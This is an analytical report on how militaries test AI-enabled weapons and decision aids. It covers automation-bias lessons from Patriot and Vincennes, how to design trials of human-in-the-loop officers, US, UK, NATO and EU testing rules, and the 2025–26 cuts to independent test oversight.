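On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic firing mode, so readying the launchers caused it to fire two missiles. Between these two incidents, a US F-16 pilot had fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking the aircraft, but no one was killed.

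Horowitz and Kahn describe the two fatal accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organisation defaulted to automated settings. A 2005 Defense Science Board review similarly found that operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The design suited a heavy missile attack. In the war's main phase, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

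The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were formally in the loop, since they decided to fire. But they had a minute to decide, a wrong label for the aircraft and no independent information to check it against. According to the British board, their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of spotting false alarms. A pre-war test that fed trained crews false missile tracks and counted how many they fired at would have measured their ability to spot false alarms.

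Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, can also fire automatically, but the Navy has used the automation differently. Scharre describes crews who choose in advance which kinds of target the system may engage and how much human approval each requires, then rehearse those settings for the ship's mission. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita likewise contrast the Army's approach, which leaned towards automatic operation, with the Navy's, which left more control with the crew. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that routine drills had left them poorly prepared for unusual situations.

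Navy-style training does not always prevent such accidents. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected this. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code while crew members reported a descending fighter. In both accounts, the crew introduced the fatal error, and more trust in the machine's data would have helped.

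The Vincennes and Patriot crews therefore erred in opposite directions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because a cruiser and a missile battery also differ in sensors, crew size, seniority and the time available. But it suggests that "trust the system less" would be bad general advice. Crews need to recognise when the machine is likely to be wrong, and testers can measure whether they do.

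### Putting the human safeguard to the test

Officials often say that a human in the loop, a person who must approve the machine's proposals, is the safeguard against its errors. This is a factual claim, so a trial should be able to disprove it. Confirming the 99-in-100 claim about the drone's officers takes 299 rejections without a mistake, but refuting it can take far fewer.

Suppose 30 officers each work through 40 launcher alerts in a simulated command post, and two of each officer's alerts are really lorries, making 60 false alerts in all. The testers want to check the claim that officers reject 99% of false alerts, and they declare before the trial that it fails if officers approve three or more of the 60. If officers really do reject 99%, the claim has only about a 2% chance of failing, but if they reject just 90%, that chance rises to 95%. Both figures assume that the mistakes are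 independent, which is why each officer sees only two lorries. At a minute per alert, the whole trial takes 20 officer-hours.

As in the safety case, the lorries have to be ones that fooled the real detector. Two errors in 40 is rare enough for officers to get used to accepting alerts, provided that the detector is about that accurate in service. Officers should know that errors occur but not how many to expect. They should also see the same kind of pictures at the same pace as in the field, and work with colleagues who are as tired as they would be there.

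An officer who rejected everything would pass this test, so the trial needs a second criterion, such as officers approving at least 90% of the real launchers within two minutes. A comparison group should judge the same pictures without the detector's labels. If unaided officers take three of the 60 lorries for launchers and officers with labels take 12, the labels are causing most of the errors that the officers are supposed to catch.

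Officers do more than approve alerts, so testers can include launchers that the detector misses and see whether officers notice them. The experiments with cadets and the public couldn't measure whether people overlook targets that the software hasn't marked, because participants always answered before any advice arrived. Testers can also freeze the map halfway through a session and time how long officers take to realise that its symbols have stopped moving.

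Finally, the testers should repeat the trial at several alert rates. If officers catch nearly all the lorries at ten alerts an hour but miss a quarter of them at sixty, the human safeguard works only up to some rate in between. The force can then write that limit into its procedures, or add officers when alerts come faster. Testers could use the same approach to set a limit on how many AI agents one person supervises.

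## What do US rules require, and is the testing being done?

The trial of the drone's officers would take only 20 officer-hours, but a rushed programme may still skip it unless a rule requires it. US test rules vary in force. Federal law requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to approve the operational test plans of major weapon programmes. The Department of Defense's directives, instructions and manuals bind its personnel, but its leaders can change them without congressional approval. Guidebooks are only advice. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes such guidance as "generally not binding and therefore optional to follow".

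The department's two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing are advisory, so a programme breaks no rule by ignoring their recommendations to search for a detector's worst cases or to integrate a drone's components gradually.

### Who has to do what

The Department of Defense's basic rule for operational testing is Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which applies whether or not a system contains AI. Testers must evaluate a system that represents what units will receive, with trained operators, in realistic conditions that include extreme environments and enemy threats. Planning must begin alongside the acquisition strategy and consider the time needed to correct faults and check the corrections.

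Manual 5000.101, which took effect on the same day in December 2024, adds duties for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The table lists the main duties under the two documents.

| Who | Main duties for an AI-enabled system |
|---|---|
| Programme manager | Give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications; set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding |
| Programme's test team | Include AI experts; help choose performance measures; feed test needs into requirements and contracts |
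| Operational test agency | Plan, run and report on operational tests; withhold the independent test dataset from the developer |
| Live-fire test organisations | Test survivability and lethality, including against attacks on the AI |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) | Issue guidance and methods for testing AI; help develop common test tools |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Approve developmental test strategies for certain major programmes; advise on others under oversight |
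| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Choose which programmes to oversee; report independently on their tests; approve exceptions to the manual for them |

The Director has power over exceptions only for programmes on the oversight list. Other programmes must also follow the manual, but it names nobody outside them to approve their exceptions. The manual is therefore less binding overall when fewer programmes are on the list.

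The Department of Defense has stricter requirements for testing the whole system than for testing the model alone. Under the manual, testers "must" evaluate how the model interacts with other components and the human-machine team, as well as the consequences of its errors. Tests of the model alone "may" include functional tests and tracking its performance during training.

As with the human-machine measures, the manual mostly requires programmes to measure things and sets no pass marks. For example, the test strategy must include precision and recall, with no required minimum for either. The operational test agency defines what counts as an adequate test. An agency under pressure might accept a small, easy test, which is a reason to have someone independent review the plan.

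### Generative AI falls outside the manual

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, because the department considers the test procedures for it the most mature. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". It therefore covers the drone's detector, but not an agent that learned to dogfight by trial and error or a language model that drafts a list of targets.

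The manual excludes generative models, but Instruction 5000.98 still applies to the systems that contain them, so testers have to put those systems in front of trained operators under realistic conditions. Testers have no required procedures for the AI itself, so each programme has to devise its own. The manual does require test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as nonsensical output or output unfaithful to its source, although hallucinations are mainly a problem of the generative models it excludes.

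The department promised to update the manual when procedures for the excluded methods mature. In December 2025, GAO reported that the research and engineering office had drafted a new developmental test policy. In its AI strategy the following month, the department ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. The table lists the duties as of December 2024, so a programme would have to check them against any later amendments.

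### Weapons that choose their own targets

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review many such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although some defensive weapons are exempt and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic developmental and operational testing. Test plans under Manual 5000.101 must satisfy the directive where it applies.

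The unarmed drone that reports launchers to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, but a version that fired at whatever its detector labelled a launcher would be. Software that recommends targets, such as the Maven Smart System, also seems to fall outside the senior review because a person still has to order the attack. This legal boundary is reasonable, but it doesn't reflect how much the person relies on the software. The system stays outside the review even if an officer approves every recommendation after two seconds, which adds almost no protection against the software's mistakes.

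### The push for speed

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for turning the armed forces into an "AI-first" force. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. The same sentence continues with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that test rules are among the things to remove, though removing blockers to testing could also mean helping testers work faster. Hegseth described such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

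The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board can't waive the operational tests that federal law requires, but it could presumably waive many of the AI-specific duties, such as withholding a test dataset from the developer, because these appear to come from the department's manual. Little public evidence shows which test requirements, if any, it has waived.

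The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering set up the board and also oversees developmental testing. Since August 2025, the CDAO, whose office issues guidance on testing AI, has reported to the same Under Secretary. Having one official responsible for all this could speed up useful changes, but that official may be under orders to remove a test requirement they should defend.

The strategy also directs the CDAO to agree a schedule with vendors so that the department can field the newest models within 30 days of their release. This is a target for what the department should be able to do, and it leaves some room not to field a particular model. Critics, including Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, treat it as a firmer mandate.

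Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. A team with its data ready can run a benchmark overnight, and each of the 30 officers in the false-launcher trial would need less than an hour. But thirty days is probably too short to arrange an exercise with a real unit from scratch. DARPA's SABER programme spreads each set of four red-team experiments over nine months. Whether the 30-day target leaves time for serious testing depends largely on how much the testers have prepared before the model comes out.

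The strategy's measures of success favour speed too. The CDAO must report monthly on how quickly the priority projects deploy software, and the department will decide future funding mainly on how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Effect on missions is a good measure if somebody checks the outcomes independently, but usage is a poor one because officers may use a detector constantly without noticing its errors. The strategy also calls for continuous field experiments and feedback from operators within days, which can expose problems that a laboratory would miss. However, operators can't report errors they don't notice, such as a launcher missing from the map.

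President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and sets a one-month deadline for deploying new models. It also makes assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and should follow the law. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not assign this work to an office or direct money to it. Their objection seems right in practice, because work that no office is responsible for is easy to postpone, especially alongside a deployment deadline that is easy to check.

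### Maven in the campaign against Iran

According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. They say this was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite Manson's book on Maven, which gives a figure of 5,000 targets in one day.

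A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift and divided the targets equally, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. At 5,000 targets a day, it would get less than three. These are not estimates of the actual review time, because Central Command presumably had many more people reviewing targets, and some targets need much less work than others. But they show why a test of the officers has to include the pace of a real campaign.

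Small error rates also matter at this scale. If one in 100 proposed targets were wrong and nobody caught the mistakes, 1,000 targets would include ten wrong ones. None of the published figures includes the real error rate, and the number of strikes doesn't show how many depended on AI. Claude is generative AI, so Manual 5000.101 as issued in 2024 did not cover that part of the system. There is little public evidence about how testers evaluated Claude and the rest of the system together before the campaign.

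On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the department increased the number of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it did not expand its evaluation staff and facilities to match.

### A smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

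GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published that June, gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
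| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Other reports give different staffing figures from before the cut. Breaking Defense, also reporting on the GAO review, lists 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people in the office, 82 of them civilians. It isn't clear why the figures differ, but they all imply that the order removed more than 60% of the civilian workforce. The office then regained some posts, mostly in space and cyber.

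The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Before the staff cuts, there were about three listed programmes for every authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes, there were nearly six per post in June 2025 and nearly four in January 2026. The shorter list therefore did not fully make up for the smaller staff, although these averages are rough because not everyone in the office assesses individual programmes.

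The list shrank partly for reasons other than the office's smaller staff. Military Times (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight. Removing a programme that has finished testing loses very little. GAO's published totals do not show how many of the 92 were in each group, so the drop does not measure how many weapons went untested.

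The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times mentions a particular shortage of electronic warfare expertise, which would matter in judging whether a jamming test of the drone was realistic. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate that handled emerging technologies. When the department stopped work under a support contract, staff had trouble accessing test data for about two months.

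The oversight office pays much less attention to fast-track programmes. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services develop prototypes and field equipment without some of the usual steps. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's oversight list. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, which would be particularly tempting for AI because it changes quickly and often starts as a prototype. The officers were describing a possibility, and GAO had not confirmed a case in which an undetected problem reached troops because of the cuts to the office. The services' own test agencies also continue to run tests.

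Congress has tried to protect the office. Section 904 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. A statement accompanying a 2026 spending law gave the office 60 days to report on the effects of the reorganisation, but it had not reported by May 2026. In August, a group of lawmakers told Hegseth that the department was not meeting the requirements of section 904. They strongly oppose the cuts in their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), so its judgements are those of one side in the dispute.

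The letter also says that by 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports gave outsiders some of the best evidence about whether major weapons worked. Without them, the public will find it harder to check the lawmakers' warnings or the department's assurance that the office can still do its job.

### What GAO found in ten AI projects

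GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate review published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department governs AI. It reports that officials counted 378 uses of AI in the department as of February 2026, though the true number is probably higher. The review focused on "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which overlaps with testing but also covers matters such as governance and training.

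GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one AI project. The examples included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main answers:

- Four of the ten said that no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.
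- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Seven said that the system's outputs would receive continuous monitoring after deployment, and three didn't know.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

The answers about requirements and risks are the most worrying for testers, who need both to decide what to test. If nobody has listed "mistakes a lorry for a launcher" as a risk, the test plan may include very few lorries. But a project with no requirement that matched the tenets may still have had ordinary technical requirements and passed tests against them. The three "don't know" answers suggest that the offices had not settled their plans for monitoring, or had not made them widely known, although Manual 5000.101 tells programmes to plan for it. Monitoring may still have taken place.

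The sample is too small and selective to support a percentage for the whole department, as GAO cautioned. Ten projects are less than 3% of the 378, and each organisation reported on only one. The survey ran from June to August 2025, only months after the manual took effect and before the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show whether the strategy affected compliance.

Some respondents described practical obstacles. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps had no access to Responsible AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force mentioned having too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the projects in the survey included tools for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage,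 so the gaps extended beyond office software.

The central office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations said that during this gap they ran into problems that working together could have eased.

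GAO recommended giving the council a charter with clear duties and a meeting schedule, and addressing the staff shortage. The department agreed to both. Neither of these modest steps would produce a test by itself, but they could keep ten organisations from separately developing ways to check similar models.

### When waiting for a test costs lives

Supporters of the cuts and the AI strategy make a serious argument that units waiting for a better detector have to keep using a worse one, and that an enemy may exploit the delay. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said the department would accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in operations. Speed matters particularly for AI because a model that spends a year in testing may be out of date before anyone uses it. Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing capacity, agree that many of the barriers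 the department removed should have gone long ago.

An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a unit faces 50 launchers a month, and its old detector finds 30 of them. A new detector would find 40 if it works as promised, but there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault will reduce this to 15. A three-month test would reveal the fault. The expected costs are

- **waiting for the test:** 0.9 × 10 × 3 = 27 launchers missed
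- **fielding at once:** 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 launchers missed for each month that the fault goes unnoticed

Waiting is worthwhile only if the unit would otherwise take more than 18 months to notice the fault. On these numbers, a force at war would be right to field the detector at once and watch it closely. If the chance of a fault were 50%, the loss from waiting would be 15 launchers, and the loss from fielding at once would be 7.5 a month. Waiting for the test would then be worthwhile if the fault would go unnoticed for more than two months.

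The dispute therefore depends largely on the chance of a fault, which nobody knows without some testing. That chance can be high when a detector moves to a new place, as Maven's did from the desert to the Philippines. The calculation also includes only missed launchers. If the fault made the drone label buses as launchers, the harm could be much greater and irreversible, and a commander might reasonably demand a test even if it had considerable drawbacks.

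Kane and Chaudhry also argue that operators who don't know how a model fails may learn to distrust it and stop using it, so rushed testing can defeat the purpose of rapid deployment. The analysts in Somalia who abandoned Maven's early software are an example. The heavy use of Maven against Iran suggests that too much trust is now at least as great a danger for US forces. Officers who find a system useful every day may stop looking for its mistakes, particularly when they have hundreds of targets to review.

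The value of independent testing is harder to include in such a calculation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that former officials thought the 2025 cuts could get weapons to units sooner but risked removing critical independent oversight. A programme manager whose success depends on delivering quickly has a reason to estimate the chance of a hidden fault at 10% rather than 50%. Someone without that incentive should check the estimate, even if the final decision is to accept the risk.

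### Testing earlier and more often

A shorter test reduces the loss from waiting. If the team could find the fault in two weeks instead of three months, the loss in the first version of the example would be only 4.5 launchers, and the test would be worthwhile if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for more than three months. GAO's December 2025 report is largely about how to make shorter tests possible.

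In June 2025, GAO found that major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from ten years in 2019. It did not blame testers for most of the delay. Programmes often start with optimistic assumptions, and tests then reveal problems that the design already had. GAO compared testing to the canary in a coal mine. Cancelling the tests would get a flawed weapon to troops sooner but would not fix its design.

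The report recommends practices that GAO had observed at leading companies:

- **Early involvement:** testers help to shape the acquisition strategy, including what data and models the contract must provide.
- **Iterative testing:** developers and testers repeatedly test small improvements, starting with the simplest version that would be useful.
- **Digital tools:** testers use digital twins (virtual copies of a product) and digital threads (linked records of its design and data).
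- **User feedback:** operators comment throughout development, under an agreement that sets out how and when.

Involving testers late can cause delays. Air Force testers told GAO that negotiations for a contractor's data and models had sometimes taken an extra year. Officials from nearly half the weapon programmes GAO examined said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers also said that programmes had historically received findings only after the final report was signed. Sharing a list of missed launchers on the day of the flight would take almost no effort.

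GAO made 13 recommendations to put these practices into binding policy. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy rejected the proposal for formal agreements with users, arguing that its policy already required programmes to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that this did not guarantee continuing feedback. According to the August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the department and the services had not yet addressed any of the 13.

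The practices seem well suited to AI, whose developers already release new versions often. GAO offers less evidence that they work in military programmes, because none of the eight it examined had used them. Unlike most of a company's customers, a military opponent may also try to deceive the system, so repeated tests need to include an opponent who can change tactics.

Each use weakens a withheld dataset a little, so a team that tests every two weeks would need a steady supply of new images and someone outside the development team to collect and protect them. One passage in Hegseth's November 2025 order on weapons buying called for both modern test infrastructure, which could help with this work, and less test oversight.

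## What do Britain, NATO and civilian standards require?

Britain's main rule on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It covers generative AI and reinforcement learning, both of which the US manual leaves out. It applies to object detectors in reconnaissance systems, agents that learn by trial and error, software that drafts courses of action, and language models for personnel work. It does not apply to public search engines, predictive text and ordinary office tools whose output carries little risk.

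JSP 936 is broad but less detailed than the US manual, which names precision and recall as measures to report. JSP 936 prescribes neither measure and has no scale of dependability. It requires confidence "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", and the owner of the risk judges whether the evidence is good enough. Two officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the drone's 12 successes in 20 snowy passes, and both would comply.

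The directive is policy rather than statute. It binds the ministry's staff and applies to suppliers through their contracts. It uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. A team may tailor a requirement that its application can't meet, provided that it assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note describes the document as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

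### Who approves an AI system

Each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. The ministry's progress report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, including the Army and the body that makes nuclear warheads. The officers make sure that processes exist but do not develop, test or certify systems. An organisation's statement could therefore be accurate without reporting any detector's recall.

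Each use of AI also gets one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how likely and how serious the harm would be. The organisation handles Minor and Moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and Severe and Critical ones go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. If a system in use behaves unacceptably, the organisation must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

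The rating is based on the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is a weakness because testing may not yet have shown that they work. Suppose the drone's team rates the danger of a wrongful strike as Severe, lists the officer's check as a safeguard, and arrives at a residual rating of Moderate. The project then needs approval only from its own organisation. But the trial with 60 lorries was meant to test whether officers catch false launchers. A cautious approver would ask for the trial's result before accepting the lower rating.

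### What British programmes have to test

The work starts well before any trial. For riskier uses, the team should record why it chose AI over an older technology. It must define the operating envelope, which the ministry calls the operational design domain, and analyse the hazards that AI introduces.

In ordinary software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. JSP 936 says that machine learning often breaks this traceability. The team must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. For example, if the drone has to recognise launchers under nets, the team would specify how many netted launchers the training and test data should contain, and in what light.

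Programmes then have several duties that they can't treat as optional unless they tailor them:

- demonstrate the AI across the operating envelope, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases
- demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the envelope
- test old behaviour as well as new after each update
- analyse any difference between the test environment and the final system, such as a different processor
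- monitor the AI's performance and its surroundings during use

British and American reports name datasets differently, which can confuse readers who compare them. In Britain, developers use "test data" to decide when the model has trained enough. A separate team then judges the finished model on "verification data", the nearest British equivalent of an independent test dataset. The training, test and verification sets must be separate, but collecting the verification data separately is only recommended. The separate team may work for the supplier, whereas a US operational test agency reports to the head of its service.

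Where AI replaces people or older equipment, the ministry allows a team to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. This gives the team a practical target when nobody can say what level of performance is good enough, but an overall comparison can hide a change in the kinds of error. Suppose analysts looking at 1,000 pictures miss 20 launchers and mistake 5 lorries for launchers, while the detector misses 8 launchers and mistakes 15 lorries. The detector makes fewer errors in total (23 against 25) but endangers three times as many lorry crews.

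Showing equivalence also takes more evidence than people tend to expect, because a small trial can miss a real difference. If the analysts and the detector are each right 80% of the time and judge different pictures, testers need about 800 pictures for each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the detector is no more than five percentage points worse.

The British rules on human-AI teams require users to take part in testing, including after software updates and retraining. An analysis of which tasks the person does and which the AI does must cover every mode of operation and leave no gap in accountability. Training should include edge cases that force the team to go back to working without the AI. For the drone's officers, that might mean working for an hour with a blank map. Programmes must also follow the ministry's general procedure for human factors, which does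 not specifically address AI.

On safety, the directive mostly refers programmes to existing defence standards, 00-056 for systems and 00-055 for software. It adds one firm limit, which is that programmes must not adopt AI where imprecise requirements or unpredictable behaviour make the assurance itself too uncertain.

### Model, data and system cards

In early 2026, the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's hub for AI, published a handbook on how to meet these duties. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, describes the short standard documents that the handbook calls for teams to keep. A model card records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, while data cards record similar information about datasets. A system card covers the deployed system and its surroundings, and is meant to be the "single source of truth" for system-level risks.

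For the drone, the model card might show 80% recall in daylight, and the data card might show that only 2% of the images contained snow. The system card would show that the unit operates in northern Norway, that reports take up to 100 seconds to arrive and that one officer handles forty alerts an hour. A reviewer might see no problem in any one card, but together they show that the detector was trained on few images of snow, works mostly in snow and is checked only by a tired officer.

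An earlier template came from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, examined AI that agencies buy from industry and whose design they don't directly oversee. The institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* describes a card with a security section, where the user enters evidence on the supply chain, compliance with cybersecurity standards and where the data are held. The method also includes guidance on how to judge that evidence and who is accountable.

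A card holds evidence but can't replace the argument in an assurance case. Its main benefit is that a blank box makes missing evidence hard to overlook, so a buyer can ask about it before signing the contract.

### The AI Model Arena

According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, the Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena went live in March 2026. It is a secure platform for comparing suppliers' models on the ministry's own use cases. Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement* reports that it can test up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Advai (2025), the company that developed the platform with the centre, says every supplier's model faces the same conditions.

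In the drone's safety case, an Arena score could support the claim that the detector labels at most one lorry in 1,000 as a launcher. The score would be relevant to the other claims only if the ministry's data matched the operating envelope or the Arena ran the model on the drone's own processor. The Arena would still not test the officers or the age of the map symbols.

The surrounding system can even reverse the ranking of components. Suppose 10,000 images arrive each hour, ten of which show launchers, and one officer can check 60 alerts an hour.

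| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Alerts per hour | about 209 | about 58 |
| Launchers among the alerts | 9 | 8.5 |
| Launchers the officer reaches in the hour | about 2.6 | 8.5 |

Model A has the higher recall, but if the officer takes alerts in no particular order, the unit finds three times as many launchers with model B. The Arena could account for this if the ministry specified how many alerts an officer can handle. More generally, whoever sets up a comparison needs to understand the system before choosing how to score the models.

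Picking the best of 100 entrants also inflates the winner's score. With a true recall of 80%, the winner would score about 89%, compared with 87% for the best of 20 detectors in the earlier example. The inflation is smaller when every model is tested on the same images, as in the Arena, because a hard set lowers all the scores together. The winner should still be tested on fresh data before its score goes into a safety case.

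The ministry seems to treat the Arena as a first step. Government Technology's *Defence AI Centre launches AI Model Arena* describes it as a way of sorting models into later development programmes and giving suppliers feedback. A Ministry of Defence (2026) notice for a September 2026 competition required suppliers to register with the Arena. The first stage of the competition used a dataset, the second was two weeks of joint development in October, and a third was due in early 2027. This order is sensible, and evidence about a whole system would have to come from the later stages.

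### Putting JSP 936 into practice

PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 study in which Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow worked through the requirements of JSP 936 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics. They conclude that the directive is a sound foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability to work.

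Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the text but did not follow programmes through trials. Their study is therefore good evidence of where the wording leaves work undone, but it does not show how many programmes fall short. The Ministry of Defence's own progress report also suggests that work remains. It describes implementation as "formative", and every organisation named the shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge in its statement. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms. The ministry says governance matches the level of AI activity, but it publishes no figures that would let an outsider check.

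Documents and images made with the help of AI must be labelled as such. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. Staff may still be adding the labels, but without a record the ministry can't easily tell how often they leave them off.

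Britain is also buying faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a three-month route for software and AI that opened in April 2026. The previous average was 6.5 years. The Ministry of Defence announced a taskforce for rapid delivery in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*. Much of the old delay probably had causes other than testing, so a shorter route need not mean less testing. The shortage of specialists is more likely to limit testing, because the few available now have to judge more systems in less time. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue that the government's renewed ambitions need firmer limits.

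### NATO, the European Union and Australia

NATO has published principles for AI but no manual for testing it. One of the four aims of its AI strategy is to promote these Principles of Responsible Use, according to *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025). The principle most relevant to testing is reliability, under which members agree to test and assure AI within well-defined uses throughout its life. The principles are political commitments, and each member decides how to carry them out.

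A NATO review board has been turning the principles into a certification standard, work that JSP 936 described as still under way in November 2024. The standard could eventually matter more than the principles, because a certificate has to be based on something that can be checked. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) offers practical advice from an air power centre that works with NATO, but states that it does not represent the alliance's policy.

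The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sold a military detector to a border police force, the Act could cover the police use. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) does address military systems, but it is a working group's white paper and does not bind governments.

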